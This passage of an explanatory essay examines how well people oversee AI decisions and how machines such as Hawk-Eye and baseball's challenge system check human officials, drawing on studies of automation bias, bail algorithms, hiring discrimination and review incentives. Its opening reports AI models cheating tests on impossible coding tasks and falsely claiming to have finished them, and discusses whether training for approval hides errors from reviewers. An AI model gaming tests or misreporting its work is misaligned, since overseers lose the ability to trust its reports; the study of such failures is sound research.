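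The examples that Bowkis and colleagues give from existing models show that errors occur, but they don't yet show that training hides them. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

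The argument is strongest where nobody learns the right answer afterwards. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this correction could come too late for AI safety, because a wrong assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system. A benefits agency is better placed because it can investigate a random sample of decisions and add the results to the training data. Training then doesn't reward errors that the ordinary reviewers would miss but an investigation would catch.

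Some of the experiments Bowkis and colleagues propose could count against their argument. Researchers could give agents problems that people have already solved but that are too recent for the model to have seen, or have non-experts review work that experts can check. If reviewers caught the same share of errors before and after the agents were trained for approval, the training would not be making errors harder for reviewers to spot. The argument would also be weaker if agents trained on easily checked tasks proved equally reliable on tasks that are hard to check. In another proposed test, one team would hide errors in a body of research and a second team, with AI assistance, would try to find them. If the second team found nearly all of them, human review with AI help would be a better safeguard than Bowkis and colleagues fear.

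## People checking machines

When a model scores a case first, the usual safeguard is a person who can overrule it. Because the reviewer sees one case at a time, she may notice a wildly wrong score but miss a small, consistent bias.

Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve and a caseworker notices only those larger than 20 points. The model in the opening example, with a bias of 1 and a noise of 8, makes errors that large on about 130 claims in 10,000. A model with a bias of 6 and a noise of 4 makes them on about 2 in 10,000. The caseworker would almost never object to the second model, although it scores more than nine in ten claimants too high.

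*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a sepsis warning model that did poorly when outside researchers tested it, though hospitals were already using it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sánchez notes that clinicians can recognise a plain contradiction at the bedside, but routine use had not revealed the model's decline.

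Reviewers may also look for errors in the wrong places. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the idea that people expect AI to fail at the tasks people find hard. A caseworker who thinks this way will study the complicated medical histories and skim the simple sums, even though a model may get those wrong too.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a caseworker approves a refusal that the medical report plainly contradicts. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them, as when a caseworker overlooks a missing document because the model did not flag it.

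Training does not reliably prevent this. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's ChatGPT advice, while the other group received correct advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT and that those who received the flawed advice had significantly lower diagnostic scores. Part of the gap may reflect how much the correct advice helped the other group.

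*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also finds that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, that junior staff agree with wrong outputs more often, and that explanations can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

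Not every study finds such deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from those of specialists who did not. But the specialists were examining the patients themselves, whereas a reviewer often has only the model's output and the file.

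### The price of attention

Reviewers may also stop looking for errors because they seldom find any. A caseworker who reviews 30 rulings a day will encounter about three errors a day if the model is wrong 10 percent of the time, but only about one every 33 working days if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation may therefore rationally choose a less reliable system, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures.

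A simple case shows why. Suppose a careful check costs the caseworker $5 worth of effort and always reveals whether the model is wrong. The agency pays her a reward R for every ruling that turns out to be correct. If she approves everything unread, she earns R with probability 1 − p, where p is the model's error rate. If she checks, she always earns it. Checking therefore gains her pR on average, and is worth the effort only if

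pR ≥ 5, or R ≥ 5/p

| Model's error rate | Reward needed per correct ruling |
|---|---|
| 10% | $50 |
| 1% | $500 |
| 0.1% | $5,000 |

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate rules based on accuracy may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Spot checks on ordinary cases don't solve the problem, because the model got most of those cases right.

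Much of the expense in this example comes from rewarding the caseworker for rulings that needed no correction. A $500 bonus paid only for genuine corrections would average $5 per claim at a 1 percent error rate. But the agency would have to determine the right answer whenever she corrected a ruling, and her income would depend on how many errors happened to reach her.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. Suppose the agency plants wrong rulings in 5 percent of the claims a reviewer checks, using claims whose correct answers it already knows, and pays her $100 for each one she corrects. Checking earns her an average of $5 per claim, however rare the model's own errors are. The agency also learns what share of the planted errors she catches. The planted errors must resemble real ones, though, or she will learn to find only the planted kind.

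Errors that follow a known pattern are much cheaper for people to check than scattered ones, even when the number of errors is the same. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims. If they could be anywhere, the agency must offer a reward of $500 on every claim, or $500,000 in all. If all 10 fall among 100 claims of a recognisable kind, the error rate there is 10 percent, and a reward of $50 on each of those claims costs $5,000 in all, but the agency can save this money only if someone knows the pattern.

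These calculations assume the reviewer works only for money, but many professionals check carefully out of duty. Even so, an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that better AI can reduce people's effort. He asked 181 recruiters to assess applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI.

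### When judges overrule a bail algorithm

Reviewers can also err by intervening too much. The most detailed field evidence comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm gave bail judges a risk score for each defendant and recommended release or detention, but the judges made the final decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied whether the judges' overrides improved on the recommendations.

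The NBER paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges overrode the algorithm for 12 percent of the low-risk defendants it recommended releasing and 54 percent of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020.

A judge who overrides the algorithm might only be more lenient than its cut-off, so Angelova and colleagues compared the two at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 percent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 70 percent it rated safest. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull had done in New York.

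On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations, although the worse ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

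The worse judges added both systematic and random error. They consistently gave too much weight to some weak predictors, such as an out-of-state address. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges showed no such drop.

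Angelova and colleagues also repeated a version of Goldberg's test by building an algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the recorded facts. The worse judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, as Goldberg's psychologists had, but the better judges outperformed their algorithm. This suggests that the better judges were noticing real broken legs, meaning relevant facts missing from the record. An agency could have identified these judges by tracking how their overrides turned out, as Meehl proposed, but not by their seniority.

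Judges who often override algorithmic recommendations may still be influenced by them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. One explanation is that a recommendation makes some decisions less risky for the judge, for example by giving her someone else to blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

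### Fair and discriminatory advice

The bail study measured accuracy, while an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

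The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well. One group of professionals decided alone. A second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

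The warning had little effect. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The human overseers therefore did not remove the machine's bias, and they added their own. The applicant preferences they had stated before making any choices affected their decisions equally in all three groups. On gender, the professionals favored women without the generic AI's advice, while the AI favored men. These opposite biases did not cancel out, and the professionals favored men when they had the AI's advice.

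The professionals followed the AI only weakly, however. Even when it graded one applicant two steps higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI every time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier paper on the experiment, describes this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Even so, they followed the AI enough for its slant to affect their choices. A University of Washington experiment also found that people choosing job candidates mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI advice, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

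In this experiment, discrimination means different treatment by gender or nationality, which is different from average error. The generic hiring AI predicted performance with 91 percent accuracy and the fair one with 85 percent, although the researchers did not test either on separate data. A reviewer who cared only about accuracy would have had no reason to reject the generic AI's advice. In interviews, 13 of the professionals generally said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

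### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer improves on a model if she corrects more of its errors than she creates. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make this precise by recording whether the person, the AI and the final decision were each right or wrong. If the final decision can differ from the model's only where the person disagreed with the model, then

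gain over the model = share of cases where she corrects it − share of cases where she wrongly overrules it

Suppose a caseworker working alone is wrong on 20 percent of claims, a model is wrong on 10 percent, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 approve-or-refuse claims, they will produce this pattern.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 720 | 80 |
| Caseworker wrong | 180 | 20 |

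The caseworker and the model disagree on 260 claims. If she insists on her own view in a random half of these, she corrects 40 of the model's errors and overturns 90 of its correct verdicts. The pair makes 150 errors, fewer than the caseworker's 200 but more than the model's 100. To improve on the model, she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to insist when she is right as when she is wrong. If the model's error rate falls to 2 percent, she must be more than 12 times as likely.

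*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two produced a gain of 0.46 when the person was better than the AI and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

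The same researchers updated the work in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers only generative AI and has 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, so more capable AI had not removed the problem. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

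People and AI did better together when they divided the work. This is only a correlation, because the experiments in which they divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

In medicine, the results depend on the task. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians scored 76 percent with access to it and 74 percent without, so they mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, however, breast screening with AI support detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44 percent without increasing false alarms. The trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's readings.

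In some recent studies, people and AI did better together than either did alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with help from a language model and a standard formula scored about 10 percent higher than the better of the person with the formula and the model with the formula. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining human and AI judgments were more accurate than either kind alone because people and AI made different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Pooling separate judgments avoids some of the difficulty of checking, since nobody has to decide when to overrule the machine.

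Campagner and colleagues found in seven clinical case studies that people intervene less when the AI is much better than they are, and so stop making the corrections that would let the pair outperform the AI. They also found that the pair can still do better despite automation bias if people and the AI err on different cases.

### Research that confirms the mistake

As models become more capable, reviewers will more often have to judge answers they could not have produced themselves. In an encouraging 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people working alone or the model by itself. Bowman's team suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

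Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts. In 399 cases from a general knowledge test, people had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they asked it nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. (Harder questions might also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.)

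A person who answers only the questions they are certain of, and accepts the model's answers to the rest, can help the pair outscore either one alone without checking anything. If the person is certain of 30 answers in 100 and the model gets 70 percent right on every kind of question, the pair will get 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79 right, 9 more than the model alone. If the model gets 99 percent right, the gain shrinks to 0.3 answers. In both cases, the person catches none of the model's errors on the other 70 questions.

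Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for people who could question it freely. People who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions for checking its answer.

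GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. After their research, the freelancers were right on 74 percent without the suggestions and 73 percent with them, so they were no more accurate than the model. On average, the odds they gave to the correct answer roughly tripled between their first estimate and their last. But when the model's answer was wrong, their confidence in it also rose during the research. It rose less than when the answer was right, by a factor of about two in the odds, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

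Many participants said they trusted the model more because they had found nothing to contradict it. This can be reasonable for a single question. Suppose research turns up a contradiction for 30 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Someone who starts out 75 percent confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should become about 80 percent confident. But her average confidence across all the wrong answers, including those where she does find a contradiction, should fall to about 66 percent. The freelancers' average rose, which fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation that participants favoured evidence for what they already believed. However, some of the rise could have been justified if the freelancers began with too little trust in the model.

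Experts judged that only 39 percent of the model's suggestions for checking would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple methods on people without expertise, so their results do not show that experts or more elaborate methods, such as a full debate, would also fail.

### What the law asks of reviewers

European law relies heavily on human reviewers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

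Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending.

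The experiments raise doubts about whether overseers can do what Article 14 expects. The physicians in Pakistan had been taught about AI and still followed planted errors, and the recruiters and bankers had been warned about discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that policies often wrongly assume human oversight will counteract an AI's biases. They recommend monitoring the final decisions of people and AI together, recording the reasons for overrides, and telling reviewers how their decisions turned out. Passi and Singh (2026) likewise argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that AI agents require more than humans in the loop.

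One reply is that human review has purposes besides correcting errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, also considers accountability and empathy. A claimant may want an official who can hear her side, explain a refusal and answer for it. Officials can do this even if their overrides do not improve accuracy on average.

Appeals also give the reviewer an advantage that people in most of these experiments lacked, because the claimant knows her own life and can point to a fact the model missed. The reviewer doesn't have to search thousands of correct rulings for a rare error. But appeals correct only wrongful denials, because people the model wrongly approves have no reason to complain. An agency would still need an audit to find out whether its model was too generous.

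The reply supports giving people access to a human official, but not treating that official's signature as proof that a ruling is accurate. An agency that has a referee approve hundreds of AI rulings a week may provide neither careful checking nor a real hearing.

### Skills that fade

Reviewers need to know how to do the work they check, and they may lose this skill if a model does most of it. This may have happened in colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But Sánchez describes another study in which the share for doctors working without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their clinics began using it routinely.

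That is a relative fall of about a fifth. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further research. The study also cannot show how long any loss of skill lasts.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters may have put in less effort without losing skill, and better incentives could restore that effort within a day. Lost skill takes longer to rebuild, and new staff who have only ever reviewed a model's decisions may never develop that skill. They might also pick up the model's bias from those decisions, which would make them less likely to notice it.

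An agency could have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims before seeing the model's output. This would keep them in practice. It would also show whether their unaided accuracy was falling, if the agency investigated enough of those claims to know the right answers.

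## Machines checking people

In professional tennis and baseball, an official makes the first call and a machine can overturn it. Cameras track the ball, so researchers know the right answer for nearly every call, including those nobody disputed. They can therefore measure how officials' decisions change when a machine may overrule them, which is much harder in a court or a benefits office.

### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye

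Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to reconstruct where a tennis ball landed, with a reported average error of 3.6 mm for a ball 67 mm across. In March 2006, top men's tournaments began letting players challenge the officials' calls. A large screen showed Hawk-Eye's reconstruction, and its result replaced the official's call. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official had been right.

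*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares officials' first calls with and without this review. Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before players could challenge, so the researchers could use its data to judge calls from both periods. The data cover 109 men's matches without review and 589 with it. They list where each ball bounced but not what the officials called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. If a player hit the ball out and still won the point, for example, the officials must have called it in. The researchers used records of challenges to identify the calls Hawk-Eye had reversed, and checked their method against videos of 43 matches.

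| Per 100 balls landing within 100 mm of a line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Out balls that officials called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| In balls that officials called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes left after challenges | 13.9 | 9.0 |

After adjusting for differences between the matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that first-call mistakes fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8 percent. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported this drop as an improvement in accuracy, but in the 2026 analysis it is small enough that it could be due to chance. There is at least no sign that officials became careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

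The kind of mistake officials made changed more clearly. For balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The difference between these two changes is statistically significant. It has the same direction but is smaller and less certain when the comparison includes only tournaments with data from both periods.

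The table also shows that, without review, the officials were biased toward calling balls "out". They made 2.7 more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls per 100 close balls. With review, the two kinds of mistake were almost equally common. These figures cover the officials' first calls, before any Hawk-Eye corrections, so the possibility of being overruled had itself nearly removed the bias.

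The same shift raised officials' mistake rate on serves landing within 20 mm of the line by 7.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 22.9 percent. Kellogg Insight suggests that officials were already watching serves as closely as they could, so the new lean towards "in" only added mistakes. On the slower shots after the serve, the mistake rate within 100 mm of the line fell by about 2.3 percentage points, although this estimate is less certain.

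### Why officials called more balls in

The two mistakes have different consequences when Hawk-Eye exposes them. If an official wrongly calls a ball in, the reversal usually settles who won the point. If an official wrongly calls a ball out, the call stops play, which cannot resume from the same position. The chair umpire must then decide, in front of the players and the crowd, whether to award the point or replay it. Almog and colleagues think officials were trying to avoid this situation.

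The correction rates support them. Challenges corrected 34 percent of the mistaken "in" calls and only 22 percent of the mistaken "out" calls. Officials who only wanted to be corrected less often would have had reason to call more balls out, but they called more balls in.

Officials also reacted to reversals during a match. After Hawk-Eye overturned a challenged "out" call, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call later close balls in than after it upheld one. Reversals of "in" calls had the opposite effect, but it was smaller, at 6.7 percentage points, and less certain.

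An early version of the study used a model of umpires' attention to estimate that they came to care twice as much about mistaken "out" calls. The 2026 version omits that model and relies on the changes in the calls themselves.

These changes affect how much a review system helps. An organisation might estimate the benefit by applying the machine to the mistakes its staff make now. In tennis, that method predicts 10.2 mistakes per 100 close balls after review, but the actual figure was 9.0. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the true benefit is about a third larger than predicted. However, the officials' new behaviour left 1.57 fewer mistaken "out" calls than predicted and 0.39 more mistaken "in" calls. The prediction would therefore overstate the benefit if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call (1.57/0.39).

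### Baseball's challenge system

When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the baseball umpire calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate, and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

In 2026, Major League Baseball introduced the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system. Only the batter, catcher or pitcher may challenge a call, and a team can keep challenging until it has been wrong twice, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* (2026). The Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that players made 10,557 challenges over the full season, about 4.35 per game, and that the system overturned 5,686 calls. The success rates had changed little since the mid-June count in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge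 Analysis* (2026).

| Who challenged | Challenges by mid-June | Overturned by mid-June | Overturned, full season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 59.4% | 59% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 47.4% | 49% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 34.8% | 40% |
| All | 4,452 | 53.3% | 54% |

The 54 percent overturn rate covers only the calls that players challenged, so it is not the share of all calls that umpires get wrong. Suppose an umpire judges 150 pitches in a game and gets 12 wrong. If players challenge four of his calls and two are overturned, the overturn rate is 50 percent, but the error rate is 8 percent and ten mistakes stand.

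In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) measured umpires' errors on all pitches, challenged or not. Even within three inches of the zone's edge, umpires disagreed with the automated zone on only about 20 percent of pitches in 2026.

The overturn rate also depends on what is at stake for the players. By mid-June, batters had won 51 percent of their challenges to a first pitch but only 37 percent with three balls and two strikes, when the call would end their turn. At that point, a challenge can be worth making even if it will probably fail. An umpire's overturn rate may therefore fall because players are making riskier challenges, even if the umpire's calls haven't improved.

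Players also leave many wrong calls unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, batters contested it about 19 to 30 percent of the time, and the fielding side 31 to 65 percent. *Challenge or Pass?* (2026) describes a called third strike against Starling Marte in the first inning. Public tracking data showed the pitch outside the zone, and his team had both challenges left. He did not use one, and the inning ended with two runners stranded.

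### Which of the umpires' slants shrank

Umpires' biases were well known long before 2026. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed more than a million calls from 2009 to 2011. They found that umpires shrink the strike zone when the batter has two strikes and expand it when he has three balls, avoiding the call that would end his turn. With two strikes, the chance of a called strike in the corners of the zone fell by as much as 19 percentage points.

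Lee and colleagues tested whether the challenge system changed such habits, using 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. Leaving out their adjustments for other influences, they describe an umpire's calls near one edge of the zone as

P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(d + α)/σ</sup>)

Here d is how many inches inside the edge of the strike zone the pitch passed, and is negative for a pitch outside it. The umpire's own boundary lies α inches outside the edge, and σ describes how gradually his calls change from ball to strike around that boundary. Thus α corresponds to bias and σ to noise. If σ is 0.8 and α is zero, a pitch 0.8 inches outside the zone has a 27 percent chance of being called a strike. If α is also 0.8, the chance is 50 percent.

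In 2026, the boundary of the umpires' strike zone moved inward, towards the automated zone, by more than the trend since 2015 predicted. The boundary's sharpness continued its earlier trend, so the clearest change, as in tennis, was in where officials placed the boundary.

Umpires' calls were still biased by the count, with the widest strike zone at three balls and no strikes and the tightest at no balls and two strikes. The boundary moved inward for every count, which brought it closer to the automated zone where it had been too wide but could move it further away where it was already too tight. Before 2026, umpires had also generally given batters with several All-Star selections a smaller zone than other batters, but this difference narrowed considerably.

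The change in mistakes was also one-sided. The share of fastballs just outside the zone that umpires called strikes fell from 42 to 25 percent, but the share of fastballs just inside it that they called balls stayed at about 15 percent. For changeups, which are slower pitches, the share just inside the zone that umpires called balls rose from 13 to 18 percent.

After the system overturned a call, umpires tended to move that edge of their zone in the direction of the correction, but Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the change at the start of their next game. A reversal seems to work more as a reminder than as training, though smaller lasting effects are possible.

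The challenge system may not be the only cause of the smaller zone. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* shows that umpires had been calling more balls since about 2021, and that their accuracy inside the zone fell especially fast in 2025. A straight trend line from 2015 could miss such a recent acceleration. The league also redefined the zone in the same year it introduced challenges. FanGraphs (2026) estimates that the zone umpires called shrank from about 454 to 439 square inches for a six-foot batter. No other league used the new definition without challenges, so there is no comparison to show how much each change contributed.

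### The right answer as a design choice

*Inside Baseball* (2026) points out that the automated zone differs from the traditional rulebook zone, which was a three-dimensional space above the plate. The automated zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and reaching from 27 to 53.5 percent of the batter's height. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier versions that followed the rulebook more closely produced calls that players found unfamiliar, so the league adjusted the zone to better fit established practice. The standard for judging umpires is therefore based partly on the umpires' own habits.

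*Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), from the umpire-rating website Umpire Scorecards, treats the automated zone as the new definition of a strike because it is the one that can overturn a call. The site still rates earlier seasons by its old method, so an umpire who made the same calls on identical pitches in 2025 and 2026 could get a different accuracy score each year.

### Wimbledon without line judges

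Baseball kept its umpires partly because people wanted them. *Inside Baseball* reports that 54 percent of players and coaches preferred challenges and only 8 percent wanted full automation. Wimbledon went further in 2025 and replaced all 300 of its line judges with Hawk-Eye, which it had previously used to check their calls.

In a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, Kartal hit a shot long, but the system did not call the ball out because its operators had switched off part of it by mistake. The chair umpire did not know this and had the players replay a point that Pavlyuchenkova had clearly won. She told him he had taken the game away from her.

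An electronic line judge makes a call only when a ball is out, so a system that is switched off sounds the same as one that has judged every ball in. Until someone notices, every out ball counts as in, and a consistent bias replaces the system's usual random errors. A benefits agency would face the same risk if its model flagged suspicious rulings and treated all others as sound. A day without flags could mean that the rulings were good or that the connection was broken. The agency could tell which by regularly submitting a ruling that the model should flag.

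In a commentary on the failure published by Armstrong (2025), Feng Li, a professor of information management, writes that Wimbledon did not seem to offer a formal challenge system or a human override. Eighty former line judges had stayed on as assistants, but they could not make calls. Li blames the institution more than the technology. He also warns that combining people with machines often makes it unclear who is responsible, so keeping the line judges would not have been enough unless somebody had decided when their judgment would count.

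### Models that expose human bias

A machine can also look for patterns in people's past decisions. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An employer who rejects an applicant can offer a respectable reason and may not know the real one. An algorithm's builders must choose what it predicts and which data it learns from, and a court can examine those choices.

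To find bias in people's past decisions, an auditor can compare two averages for each kind of case x:

bias(x) = f(x) − g(x)

Here f(x) is what officials decide on average in such cases, and g(x) is the average correct answer. A model trained on past decisions estimates f and averages out most of the officials' noise. For example, Lee and colleagues fitted a model of the strike zone to umpires' calls, with the count as one of the inputs, and took the correct answers from the cameras. In the New York bail research, a similar comparison showed that judges gave too much weight to the current charge.

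Critics object that a model trained on biased decisions will learn the bias. This is true of a model trained to predict caseworkers' scores, and it makes that model a poor checker. Suppose claims based on chronic pain deserve 50 points on average but caseworkers give them 40. A model trained on those scores will predict 40. If one caseworker correctly gives 50, the model will flag her score as 10 points too high, while her colleagues' scores will pass. Checking scores this way would reduce the noise between caseworkers but preserve the bias they share.

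An auditor wants the model to learn the bias, because she can then measure it against g. A checker can also learn from g directly, as the New York bail algorithm did from defendants' later conduct. But records of outcomes can be biased too. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests will overestimate that group's risk. And for many decisions, such as whether a claimant needs constant care, no later event reveals the correct answer.

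Language models have also started to review people's judgments. In *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?*, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues (2025) used a system of language models to comment on more than 20,000 randomly selected peer reviews for the machine learning conference ICLR. The system pointed out vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the papers and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27 percent revised their reviews, and researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The trial could not show whether the reviewers' verdicts became more accurate, because nobody knew which verdicts the papers deserved.

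A language model may share the views of the people it checks. In the Polish disability study, most of the models shared the physicians' narrow reading of "basic life needs". If those models had checked the decisions, they would probably have accepted the physicians' refusals and flagged the psychologists' approvals, whether or not the physicians' reading was right.

### From the court to the office

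Other workers could well react to review as the tennis officials did, by avoiding the mistake with the more unpleasant consequences. David Almog gives the example of a bail judge whom an algorithm can overrule for releasing someone dangerous. The judge might start releasing fewer people.

Suppose an agency's caseworkers make 50 wrong approvals and 50 wrong refusals per 1,000 claims, and a model that reviews only approvals corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones. If the caseworkers decide as before, 30 wrong approvals and 50 wrong refusals remain, for a total of 80 mistakes. If they become stricter to avoid being overruled, they might make 40 wrong approvals and 70 wrong refusals. After the model's review, 24 wrong approvals and 70 wrong refusals would remain. That is 94 mistakes, only 6 fewer than without the model, and most of the harm would fall on people who deserved support. The agency's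 record of corrections would still look good because it would cover only approvals.

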